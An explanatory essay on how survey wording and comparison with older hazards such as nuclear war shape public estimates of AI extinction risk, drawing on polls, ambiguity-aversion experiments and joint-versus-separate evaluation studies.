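# Judging AI risk alone and beside familiar hazards

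## What it means to judge AI risk alone or beside other hazards

Pollsters and researchers have asked the public, specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) and experienced forecasters how dangerous advanced AI may be. Many of their questions concern extinction risk, the probability that humanity dies out by a stated date, usually 2100. Humanity has never died out, so nobody can check the answers against past cases. The answers also depend on elicitation, meaning how the questions are worded and ordered, what answer scale they use and what information accompanies them. Part of elicitation is choosing whether people judge AI alone or alongside older hazards such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

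Two American polls show how much answers to the two kinds of question can differ. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned, 35% somewhat). In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from August, only 16% put AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction. Because the questions measure different things, the gap does not show that anyone's belief changed, or that thinking about nuclear war makes people less afraid of AI. The same person could consistently worry about AI and believe that three other things are likelier to kill everyone. Some real change of opinion may also contribute to the gap, since the polls were thirteen months apart and Quinnipiac's followed a round of public warnings about rogue AI agents.

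### Probability, concern, rank and priority

Probability is how likely a person thinks an outcome is, whether they answer with a number or a word such as "likely". Concern is how much the outcome worries them. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about both for nine possible causes of human extinction, and the causes ranked differently by probability than by concern. In that poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one. Perhaps people who expect God to end the world don't think that would be bad, or see no use in worrying. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% may reasonably be very concerned about it, because extinction would be so severe.

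Concern also depends on how strong a claim the question contains. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and personal privacy*, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race. That is 32 points lower than Quinnipiac's figure, even though "a technology" covers more than AI. Quinnipiac asked about systems that could potentially threaten survival, and it is easier to be concerned about a possible threat than about a definite end. Other differences between the polls may also have contributed to the gap.

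A hazard's rank is its place among other hazards, and it doesn't show how large the risk is. Suppose someone gives nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic a 6% chance each of ending humanity, and AI a 5% chance. AI would not be in that person's top three. A second person who gave AI a 0.01% chance and everything else less would rank AI first. News about one hazard can also change the rank of another, even if nobody has reconsidered the other.

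Priority for action is how much effort, money or political attention a hazard should get. It depends on the hazard's probability, the cost of acting and the chance that acting would help. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely listed AI, compared with 6% of all voters (the published figures are rounded). In this poll, expecting AI to end humanity had almost no bearing on whether a voter ranked it as a leading issue.

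Most Americans do want something done about AI. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 74% called it very important that the United States establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Those questions let people support AI rules without giving up anything except faster development, whereas in Jain's question AI competed with every other political issue for two places. As with the opening figures on danger, the share of people who give AI priority is large when they judge it alone and small when they compare it with other issues.

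Some prominent judgements report none of these quantities. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, announced that the magazine's Science and Security Board had set the Doomsday Clock closer to midnight than ever before because of the combined dangers from nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI. Readers can't convert the 85 seconds into a probability or work out how much AI contributed to the setting.

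### Four ways to put AI beside something else

A survey can have people rate AI and other hazards one at a time, as YouGov did with its nine causes in 2023. Respondents can rate one hazard highly without rating another lower, so they may be worried about all of them. One in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, and 17% were that concerned about none. The other hazards affect the rating of AI only indirectly, if at all, for instance by changing what a respondent takes "somewhat concerned" to mean.

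Asking people to choose from a list works differently, because each hazard they pick leaves fewer picks for the others. YouGov's 2025 question allowed up to three picks from eleven named causes, ranging from nuclear war to a zombie apocalypse. The Existential Risk Observatory gave no list and asked American and Dutch respondents to write down their own top three causes of extinction by 2100 (Rethink Priorities, 2024). In that format, AI is compared with other hazards only if respondents think of it unprompted.

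A survey question can also contain the comparison itself. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose agents. The answers show which possibility worries people more but not how worried they are, because people terrified of both and people barely bothered by either have to choose between the same two options. Statements that call for action against AI risk "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, as a widely signed open letter did in 2023, also make a comparison, though of priority rather than worry.

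Lastly, a questionnaire can show reference events of known frequency, such as death by lightning, to help people place an unfamiliar probability on the scale. Respondents are not choosing between AI and lightning, so a reference event cannot lower AI's rating by competing with it, as items in a list can. But it can change the number a person writes by showing how small a small probability is. Because these arrangements affect answers differently, a finding about one does not carry over to another, and the claim that "comparison lowers estimates of AI risk" is too vague to test without specifying the arrangement.

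### Medians, points and ratios

Reports usually summarise a set of probability estimates by the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked by size. The median may not be a common answer. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the likelihood of extinction from AI by 2100, the median was around 15%, but the most frequent answer was about 1%. Either figure alone would be rather misleading. The mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by their number, would be different again, since a few answers near 100% can raise it substantially without changing the median.

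Researchers can also state the difference between two estimates in percentage points or as a ratio. Estimates of 3% and 0.3% differ by 2.7 percentage points, so they almost overlap on a slider from 0 to 100. But they also differ by a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. With eight billion people alive, they correspond to 240 million and 24 million expected deaths. A fall from 60% to 57.3% is also 2.7 points, but the ratio is barely above one. An experimenter whose treatment moved the median from 3% to 0.3% could truthfully report a tiny effect or an enormous one, depending on the measure used.

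### Novelty, dread and ambiguity

AI is newer than nuclear war, and psychologists have measured this sort of difference between hazards since the 1970s with what they call the psychometric approach. People rate many hazards on many scales, and researchers use factor analysis to combine the scales that rise and fall together into a few underlying dimensions. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues had members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. The ratings produced two factors, dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk covered consequences that are catastrophic, certain to be fatal and frightening at gut level. Unknown risk covered hazards that are new, involuntary, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed. Later work, including Slovic's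 *Perception of risk* (1987), added lack of control to the dread factor.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans in 2013 and again found two factors, with dread now the more influential. One of their scales gives a usable meaning to "novel" and "familiar". Participants rated whether the risks were "new and novel ones, or old and familiar ones", from 1 for new to 7 for old. A risk is familiar in this sense if people have known about it for a long time, even if nobody knows the odds.

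The main measure of perceived risk in that study was itself a comparison. Participants put all 30 items in order, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Handguns averaged 77, nuclear power 64 and motor vehicles 50. None of these is a probability, and a different item at the bottom of the list would have rescaled everything above it. Nor did the scores predict a wish for action. Participants also stated how many times safer each item would have to become, and the answers had no significant correlation with perceived risk, although in 1978 the two had gone together. Handguns, at the top for risk, came out as acceptable more or less as they were, whereas motor vehicles needed to be nearly eight times safer. (So did skiing, by a factor of about twelve among those who had rated risks, which suggests that single figures from so small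 a sample deserve little weight.)

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI, on theoretical grounds, as high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) had 300 Italian workers, about half of them in the IT sector, rate seven digital hazards on seven-point scales. Generative AI scored highest on unknown risk at 4.50, followed by sharing information on social media at 3.56. It ranked in the middle on dread, at 4.39. But it was second from bottom on judged risk, at 3.94, while malware, phishing and the theft of identities and credentials all scored above 6. Workers who dreaded generative AI more also judged it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but how unfamiliar they found it was unrelated to how risky they judged it (−0.05).

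This is evidence against the simple explanation that people think AI is dangerous because it is new, but it is weak evidence about how they judge the risk of extinction. The questionnaire defined generative AI as technology that produces images, text and video, and gave ChatGPT as an example. A worker with ChatGPT in mind is probably not thinking about human extinction. The two factors are also less stable than their long history suggests. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined American perceptions of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor.

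Novelty and dread are separate properties. Across the 30 items that Fox-Glassman and Weber used, the correlation between a risk's age and dread was only −0.19. For example, people dread handguns, which are old, but hardly anyone dreads food colouring, which is newer. Ambiguity, a third property, is uncertainty about the probability itself because relevant information is missing. Novelty and ambiguity are easy to confuse because they often occur together. In the same data, people thought science knew less about newer risks (the correlation had an absolute value of 0.67).

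A hazard can be outside everyone's experience and still have a probability that is fairly well known. No living person has experienced the impact of a large asteroid, but astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across. On that basis, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the chance of an asteroid that size hitting Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000.

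Nuclear war is the reverse case, a familiar hazard whose probability is poorly known. People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945, and in YouGov's 2023 survey 70% of Americans thought them at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate the probability. Researchers also disagree about the consequences. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly because soot would block sunlight and harvests would fail, while in 2019 Reisner and colleagues had predicted less soot and milder effects. YouGov's *Nuclear fears rise among extinction worries* reports that the share of Britons who named nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction rose from 43% in January 2022 to 61% after Russia invaded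 Ukraine. That may have been a sensible response to the news, but one would also expect opinion to shift like this when nobody knows the probability with much confidence.

*Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, finds "deep uncertainty" in the study of the whole topic, not only AI. Ambiguity aversion is the preference for betting on known probabilities over unknown ones. Comparing AI with nuclear war is an awkward test of it because neither hazard's probability is known. AI may well be the more ambiguous of the two, but its novelty does not establish this.

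## Comparative ignorance and what it predicts about risk estimates

Research on ambiguity aversion starts from a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn contains 100 red and black balls, but the player does not know how many of each. The player names a colour, draws a ball from either urn without looking, and wins a prize if the colours match. Most people would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they name.

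This is odd if bets reveal beliefs. Frank Ramsey and later Leonard Savage proposed measuring a person's probabilities by the bets that person prefers. By that method, someone who prefers to bet on red from the known urn must think a ball from the unknown urn is less than 50% likely to be red. The same person also prefers to bet on black from the known urn, so must think black is less than 50% likely too. But the ball must be red or black, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Either people have incoherent beliefs about the unknown urn, or their choice of bet depends on something besides belief.

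Ellsberg ran no formal experiments, as Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, points out, but many researchers have since confirmed the preference. People tend to regard it as ordinary caution, and few of those Ellsberg spoke to changed their minds when he explained Savage's reasoning. Whelan shows that the unknown urn is in fact no riskier, if risk means the variance of the payoff. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let P be the unknown chance of winning, with an average value of μ. The variance of the payoff is the average variance at each possible value of P, plus the variance of P itself:

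E[P(1 − P)] + Var(P) = (μ − E[P²]) + (E[P²] − μ²) = μ(1 − μ)

How widely P might vary has dropped out. If the chance is certainly 0.5, the variance is 0.25. If the chance is either 0.2 or 0.8, and each is equally likely, the average variance is 0.16 and the variance of P is 0.09, which again makes 0.25. A person who dislikes only variance should therefore not care which urn they draw from. (This is true of a single draw. Over many draws from the same urn, a bad mixture would lose again and again.)

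People also sometimes prefer vague bets to precise ones. In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) recruited 23 students who considered themselves knowledgeable about politics or about football, but not both. The students predicted the winners of 20 football games and of 20 state contests in the 1988 presidential election, and gave a probability for each prediction. The researchers then matched each prediction with a draw of numbered chips that had the same chance of winning. A prediction made with 70% confidence, for example, was matched with a draw in which 70 of 100 chips won. When the students ranked the bets from 1 (best) to 3, predictions in their own subject averaged 1.64, the chips 2.12 and predictions in the other subject 2.23. Both kinds of prediction are vaguer than a draw of chips, so a general dislike of vagueness cannot explain why the students ranked one kind above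 the chips and the other below. Bets in the students' own subject would also have won less often than the chips, 60% of the time against 69%.

Heath and Tversky propose that people bet for credit as well as money. A football expert can take credit for a win and call a loss an upset. Someone ignorant of football gets no credit for a lucky guess and looks foolish after a wrong one. *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum, 2021) reviews experiments that fit this account. Ambiguity aversion grew when other people were watching, and it shrank or disappeared when the observers did not know which outcome the player wanted.

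### Bets priced together and apart

Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, proposed that people are put off by ambiguity when a contrast with a less ambiguous event, or with people who know more, makes them feel ignorant. They called this the comparative ignorance hypothesis. Someone who considers the unknown urn by itself will try to judge the chance of winning and pay little attention to how good the evidence is. If they compare it with the known urn, the missing information is hard to ignore.

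Their best-known test used two bags of 100 poker chips. One bag held 50 red chips and 50 black, and the mixture in the other was unknown. *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005) reports that 141 Stanford undergraduates stated the most they would pay for a ticket worth $100 if they won and nothing otherwise. One group priced both bets, a second priced only the clear bet (the known bag), and a third priced only the vague bet (the unknown bag).

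| Mean price of a ticket | Clear bet | Vague bet |
|---|---|---|
| Same people priced both | $24.34 | $14.85 |
| Different people priced each | $17.94 | $18.42 |

When people could compare the two bets, they priced the clear one $9.49 higher than the vague one. When they priced the bets separately, that gap disappeared and the vague bet came out 48 cents ahead. Relative to the separate prices, comparison lowered the price of the vague bet by $3.57 and raised the price of the clear one by $6.40, so most of the gap came from people paying more for the clear bet. If the same pattern held for hazards, AI could fall behind nuclear war in a comparison because estimates for nuclear war had risen, even if no one thought AI was less dangerous than before.

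Dolan and Jones (2002), in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, describe two more of Fox and Tversky's studies. One was much like the first but used real monetary incentives, and the results were similar. The other used a bag of 30 balls, ten white and the rest red and blue in an unknown mixture. Participants priced tickets that paid $50 if they won. A ticket on white had a known chance of one third, and a ticket on "red or blue" a known chance of two thirds. A ticket on red alone could have any chance from zero to two thirds, and a ticket on "blue or white" any chance from one third to certainty. Some people priced all four tickets, while others priced only the two with known chances or only the two with uncertain chances. The results again fitted the comparative ignorance hypothesis, more so for the tickets with the better chance of winning. Fox and Tversky expected some ambiguity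 aversion here even without a direct comparison, because everyone had read that the bag held known and unknown quantities of different colors.

A study of the weather is closer to the case of AI than a study of urns, because few people have opinions about urns. As Whelan recounts it, Fox and Tversky asked how much people would pay for a ticket worth $100 if the temperature in San Francisco on a future day was above a certain level, and for a ticket that paid if it was at or below that level. They asked about the same two tickets for Istanbul. People who knew San Francisco's weather better than Istanbul's would pay more for the San Francisco tickets. Asking about both sides rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people would pay less for the warm-weather ticket on Istanbul because they thought Istanbul was cold. In that case they should have been willing to pay more for the cold-weather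 ticket on Istanbul than for the one on San Francisco, but they would pay less for that one too.

### Does the effect survive?

Chow and Sarin repeated the urn studies in 2001. According to Dolan and Jones, people who priced only the clear bet still gave it a higher value than other people gave the vague bet alone, although the gap was smaller than among people who priced both. A significant gap also remained in another of Chow and Sarin's studies, where nobody knew that any other bet existed.

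Arlo-Costa and Helzner found a much larger gap between clear and vague bets among people who priced only one of them. They had 97 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University price a ticket worth $55 as the first question on a questionnaire. In one pair of groups, the clear bet averaged $15.33 and the vague bet $5.42. In a second pair, the averages were $13.65 and $6.40. The vague bet was worth about 35% as much as the clear one in the first pair and 47% in the second. In Fox and Tversky's study, it was worth 61% as much even to people who compared the two. Removing students who gave inconsistent answers made little difference. One weakness is that the researchers assigned whole discussion classes to the groups instead of individual students. Another is that later questions mentioned both bags, so anyone who read ahead could have made the comparison, though reading ahead would have to be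 very common to produce a gap of that size. Arlo-Costa and Helzner conclude that people care about vagueness in its own right, as Ellsberg thought.

Dolan and Jones tested the hypothesis at eight levels of probability, from 5% to 95%, with 93 students at the University of Newcastle who played one of their £10 bets for real. They found no sign that comparison widened the gap between the prices students gave for precise and vague bets. For instance, they added each student's prices for an 80% chance and a 20% chance, then did the same for vague bets centred on those values. The median totals for precise and vague bets differed by £0.70 among students who saw both kinds and by £1.55 among students who saw only one, whereas comparative ignorance predicts a larger difference among those who saw both. I would not read much into this reversal, with about 30 students in each group, but the result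 hardly supports the theory.

Güney and Newell (2019), in *An exploratory investigation of the impact of evaluation context on ambiguity aversion*, ran a larger test online, with hypothetical $100 prizes. When 354 people stated the most they would pay for a bet, comparison widened the gap, with borderline significance (p = 0.051). When another 363 stated the least they would accept to give a bet up, the widening was not significant (p = 0.129). *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* reports more favourable evidence from an asset market experiment, which supported comparative ignorance when participants traded with each other.

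Together, the results suggest that ambiguity aversion usually shrinks without comparison but does not reliably vanish. Dolan and Jones's result makes even the shrinking uncertain. Fox and Tversky could reply to such findings because they defined comparison by what a person thinks about rather than by what is on the page. Someone who sees only the unknown urn may think of a 50-50 urn unprompted. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any remaining aversion could come from a comparison nobody observed.

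Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum have since narrowed the theory. They distinguish uncertainty about things that somebody could know, such as the mixture in an urn, from uncertainty about random events, such as which ball comes out. They argue that people dislike betting on their own ignorance only when the answer seems knowable. One of their tests adds a third bet to Ellsberg's two, in which the player guesses the majority colour in the unknown urn. Someone with no reason to favour either colour has a 50% chance of winning any of the three bets. But a wrong guess about the majority colour always loses, whereas a player who draws a ball from that urn can misjudge the mixture and still win. Across six experiments, ambiguity-averse people preferred bets that depended more on luck, and this preference grew as they knew less about the subject. Describing the same bet as more random or more knowable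 also changed how attractive people found it.

### From urns to AI

These findings suggest an argument about AI, though each step can fail. People know less about the danger from AI than about the danger from nuclear war. Comparing the two makes them notice this, which makes them less willing to bet that an AI disaster will happen. Being less willing to bet on something means thinking it less probable, so the comparison lowers people's estimates of AI risk.

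Comparative ignorance depends on how knowledgeable a person feels, which may have little to do with how well science understands the hazard. Many members of the public have heard about nuclear war all their lives and probably feel they know more about it than about AI. A machine-learning researcher may feel the opposite, and the theory would then predict the opposite effect. It also matters whether the answer seems knowable. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Chow and Sarin in which people bet on which of two apples had more seeds. They would pay more to bet before anyone had cut the apples open than after someone else had counted the seeds. A respondent who believes that nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe has less reason to feel ignorant than one who believes that the AI companies know. By the same logic, people could feel more ignorant about nuclear war, since governments hold secret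 information about it.

Not every comparison draws attention to ignorance. The urn experiments mostly set one clear bet against one vague bet, while surveys of extinction risk often present nine or eleven hazards. Güney and Newell tested a longer list by adding three more bets to the usual two. The price of the clear bet fell and the price of the vague bet stayed about the same, so the gap between them narrowed. Adding only one extra bet had no clear effect. They suggest that when people see several bets, they assess each more or less on its own merits. If hazards behave like bets in this respect, a long list should produce less comparative ignorance than a question about AI and nuclear war alone.

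The order of questions could matter too. Fox and Weber argued in 2002 that people judge the first item in a questionnaire by itself and compare later items with it. If so, respondents who rate AI first judge it alone, even if eight other hazards follow. A survey that randomises the order of its hazards would therefore mix isolated and comparative judgements of AI, and its average rating for AI would understate any effect of comparison.

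### Losses and long shots

Even respondents who notice their ignorance may not shy away from the vaguer hazard. Most of the experiments offered people a moderate chance of winning money, whereas extinction is a loss, and most people who estimate its probability give a low number. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested gains, losses and different likelihoods with more than 500 participants. They found the usual aversion for gains of moderate likelihood, but with losses or lower likelihoods, participants were neutral towards ambiguity or even preferred it. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Ambiguity attitudes*, reviewed the literature and found mixed results on what strengthens or weakens ambiguity aversion, the psychology behind it and its relation to behaviour outside the laboratory.

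Heath and Tversky report an unpublished experiment by Parayre and Kahneman that comes closest to the case of an unlikely disaster. Participants chose between a clear chance of 7.5% and a vague one of anywhere from 0 to 15%. When the outcome was a gain of $100, 74% chose the vague chance and 12% the clear one. When it was a loss of $100, 66% chose the clear chance. This second finding disagrees with Kocher and colleagues' result for losses, and the disagreement concerns unlikely losses, the category that includes extinction.

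Both patterns would make sense if people thought the vague chance was the larger one. Parayre and Kahneman tested this by asking a separate group to judge likelihoods on a scale that used lengths instead of numbers. Comparing a clear 5% chance with a vague range of 0 to 10%, 47% of the group judged the vague event more probable and 28% the clear one. Comparing a clear 90% chance with a range of 80% to 100%, 50% judged the clear event more probable and 21% the vague one. Vagueness appears to make small probabilities look bigger and large ones smaller.

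Heath and Tversky found the same pull in a more realistic setting. They asked people to imagine working at an insurance company and having estimated a 1% chance that a product was defective. One group read that they felt confident about the estimate, and the other read that they felt considerable uncertainty. In the confident group, 45% expected their next estimate to be above 1%, compared with 75% in the uncertain group. When the starting estimate was 90%, the share who expected the next one to be lower was 29% in the confident group and 58% in the uncertain group.

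This need not be a mistake. Suppose someone's best guess is that a hazard has a 1% chance of happening, but they think there is a one in ten chance that the experts are badly wrong and the true figure is 20%. Their overall probability should be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, nearly three times their best guess. A 1% estimate can be too low by far more than it can be too high. So if comparing AI with nuclear war made people realise how little anyone knows about AI, those who started with a small number might have good reason to raise it, which is the opposite of the conclusion drawn from comparative ignorance.

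### Why a lower price is not a lower probability

The weakest step is inferring probabilities from bets. Heath and Tversky asked 68 Stanford students, who knew more about student housing there than at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, to price tickets that paid $15 if a statement was true. The median price was $7.50 for a ticket on more than 85% of Stanford undergraduates getting housing on campus, and $10 for a ticket on the opposite. For tickets on more than 70% of Las Vegas undergraduates getting housing on campus, and on the opposite, the median prices were $3 and $7. Dividing each price by the $15 prize, as though people paid exactly what they thought a ticket was worth, gives probabilities of 50% and 67% for Stanford, and 20% and 47% for Las Vegas. The first pair adds up to 117% and the second to 67%, instead of 100%.

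Different students priced each ticket, so no individual contradicted themselves. But no sensible set of beliefs about housing would make both Las Vegas tickets worth so much less than both Stanford tickets. Across all twelve pairs of subjects, people paid an average of $7.12 for tickets on the familiar subject and $5.96 for tickets on the unfamiliar one, a premium of nearly 20%. They were paying for familiarity as well as for the chance of winning, and you can't tell from the price of a single ticket how much went to each.

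The same problem would arise with a bet on whether AI will cause a disaster by 2040, short of extinction so that the winner could collect. Suppose a person believes the chance is 5%, and would pay $5 for a ticket worth $100 if the disaster happens and $95 for a ticket worth $100 if it does not. After comparing AI with nuclear war, the person still believes the chance is 5% but feels ignorant about AI, and will pay only $4 for the first ticket and $80 for the second. A researcher who asked only about the first ticket would conclude that the perceived risk had fallen from 5% to 4%, while one who asked only about the second would conclude that it had risen from 5% to 20%.

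Most surveys ask for a probability and involve no bet, so the argument applies to them only if people's reluctance to bet also affects the probabilities they state. Heath and Tversky's experiments suggest that much of it does not. Students who knew either politics or football preferred to bet on their own subject even when they had given predictions in the two subjects equal probabilities. If they had already lowered their probabilities for the unfamiliar predictions because of the unfamiliarity, the matched bets should have been about equally attractive. The students were overconfident in both subjects, and more so in their own, so the preference can't be explained by their understating their confidence in the subject they knew.

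Credit and blame also seem unlikely to affect a typical survey answer. A student who prices a bet may soon look foolish, but someone who anonymously tells a pollster that AI has a 3% chance of ending humanity by 2100 will probably never hear about it again, and nobody would be left to blame them if it happened. Forecasters and public figures who give estimates under their own names have more at stake, so comparative ignorance may influence them more than it does the public. However, they might respond by declining to give a number, which would change who is in the sample rather than what anyone believes.

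Researchers can design studies that separate belief from reluctance. *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments* studied a representative sample of investors, who considered a familiar company's stock, a local and a foreign stock index, and a cryptocurrency. It estimated each investor's ambiguity aversion separately from how ambiguous they thought each asset was, while allowing for their unknown beliefs about how likely each outcome was. Investors who were averse to ambiguity in one asset tended to be averse to it in the others, which suggests that the aversion may be more a trait of the person than a reaction to a particular unfamiliar thing.

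A survey experiment could apply the two-sided method to AI without betting. Researchers would randomly assign people to consider AI alone or beside nuclear war, then ask half of each group for the chance that AI causes a given disaster and the other half for the chance that it does not. If comparison makes people think AI is less dangerous, the average estimate that it causes the disaster should fall, and the average estimate that it does not should rise by about as much. If comparison only makes people reluctant to commit themselves on a subject they know little about, both averages should fall. Surveys normally ask only for the chance of disaster, which should fall in either case, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

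## Joint and separate evaluation

A comparison with nuclear war could change what people say about AI even if nobody felt ignorant about either. Someone may be quite sure that AI has a 3% chance of ending humanity by 2100 and still not know whether 3% is a lot. Evaluability is how easily a person can tell whether a value is high or low without something to compare it with. It differs from the feeling of competence on which comparative ignorance depends. For example, a machine-learning researcher may trust her own 3% estimate but not know what figure would be normal for a threat to civilisation. An insurance actuary may see at once that 3% is enormous, yet feel unqualified to guess about AI.

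Even a precise figure can have low evaluability. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room abroad costs $50 a night. The traveller knows exactly how much $50 is, but can't tell whether the room is cheap without knowing what other hotels there charge.

To show how much such knowledge matters, they had 294 students rate an imaginary foreign applicant to a university. Each student saw one score from an unfamiliar exam. Some learned nothing about other people's scores, some learned the average (1,250), and some learned the worst and best (1,100 and 1,400). The table gives the mean ratings of the applicant's potential, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good).

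| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students given no reference information gave almost the same rating whatever the score, and the small differences could have been due to chance. Those who knew the average rated scores above it differently from scores below it, but rated scores on the same side of it similarly. Only students who knew the range rated all four scores differently.

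People's answers also barely change when the numbers are lives. In a study by Desvousges and colleagues, which Hsee and colleagues cite, separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds a year from dying in oil ponds. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88. *When Is More Better?* (2005) attributes such insensitivity to three conditions: people rely on feeling, they can't evaluate the quantity by itself, and they see one item at a time. A question about AI alone may well meet all three. If so, people who put the chance of extinction at 0.5% and people who put it at 5% could report about the same level of concern.

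### Dictionaries and CD players

Separate evaluation means judging one item without seeing the others, and joint evaluation means judging several items side by side. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed that switching between them can reverse people's preferences. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine being music majors in a used book store, planning to spend between $10 and $50 on a music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. One group priced both dictionaries. Two other groups each priced one, which they believed was the only music dictionary in the store.

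Students who saw both dictionaries would pay more for the one with 20,000 entries, but among students who saw only one, those offered the smaller dictionary would pay more. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect, so students who saw one dictionary judged it mostly by the condition of its cover. Seeing both made the number of entries easy to judge too, and students gave it more weight than the tear.

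The preference for the larger dictionary in joint evaluation was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the opposite preference in separate evaluation might have been (p = 0.1). The experiment does establish that the difference between the two prices changed with the mode of evaluation (p < 0.001).

In a second study, Hsee asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer who was to use a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the one with better grades, a difference far too large to be chance. Students who saw both offered $33,200 and $31,200, respectively. Unlike in the first study, the weaker evidence came from joint evaluation, where the preference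 for experience was doubtful (p = 0.1). Together, the two studies are good evidence that preferences reverse.

If the reversal occurs because people lack a standard for judging a value, giving them one should remove it. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% total harmonic distortion, and the other held 20 and had 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound. Half also learned that most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. The table shows the mean prices they would pay.

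| | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Joint evaluation, no range given | $228 | $204 |
| Separate evaluation, no range given | $212 | $256 |
| Joint evaluation, range given | $222 | $186 |
| Separate evaluation, range given | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, people valued the 20-disc player at $44 more than the other in separate evaluation and $24 less in joint evaluation. With the range, they valued it less in both. One sentence of background information had the same effect as a comparison, mainly because it lowered the 20-disc player's value in separate evaluation from $256 to $177. The range showed that the player's distortion was near the worst on the market, which people could not have known from "0.01%" alone.

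Explaining only one feature's scale can have the opposite effect. In another of Hsee's studies, 98 students priced two televisions that had scores for picture clarity and warranty. When students didn't know what either score meant, they priced the television with the clearer picture higher in both joint and separate evaluation. When Hsee explained that the warranty score was in months, students priced the television with the longer warranty higher in separate evaluation, though the difference was not statistically reliable (p = 0.12). Telling people how to interpret one feature of a hazard, such as its death toll so far, could similarly lead them to give that feature more weight than features they still can't interpret.

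Hsee and Zhang (2010), in *General Evaluability Theory*, extended these findings into an account of when people respond to differences in something they care about. Their response depends on whether they judge options jointly or separately (mode), whether they know what values are usual or possible (knowledge), and whether they have an inborn standard for the quantity (nature). People can tell that a room is freezing without comparing it to another room, but most would need to see other diamonds to tell whether one was large. Nobody has an inborn sense of extinction probabilities, and few people know what values are usual, so the mode of evaluation should matter a great deal when people judge them.

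The theory also covers how people mispredict their own or others' sensitivity to a difference. A researcher working with a table of nine hazards can see that 10% is far worse than 1%. That researcher could easily overestimate how differently a newspaper reader, who hears one figure about AI and nothing about other hazards, would react to 10% than to 1%.

### Coral reefs and cancer

AI and a pandemic have fewer features in common than two dictionaries or two CD players do, so studies of unlike public causes are closer to the case of AI. Hsee and colleagues describe one such study from Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade's *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999), which asked people about multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) among the elderly and cyanide fishing in coral reefs around Asia. People who considered one problem at a time rated cyanide fishing as more important and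 expected more satisfaction from giving money to stop it. People who saw both problems together rated the cancer higher on both measures.

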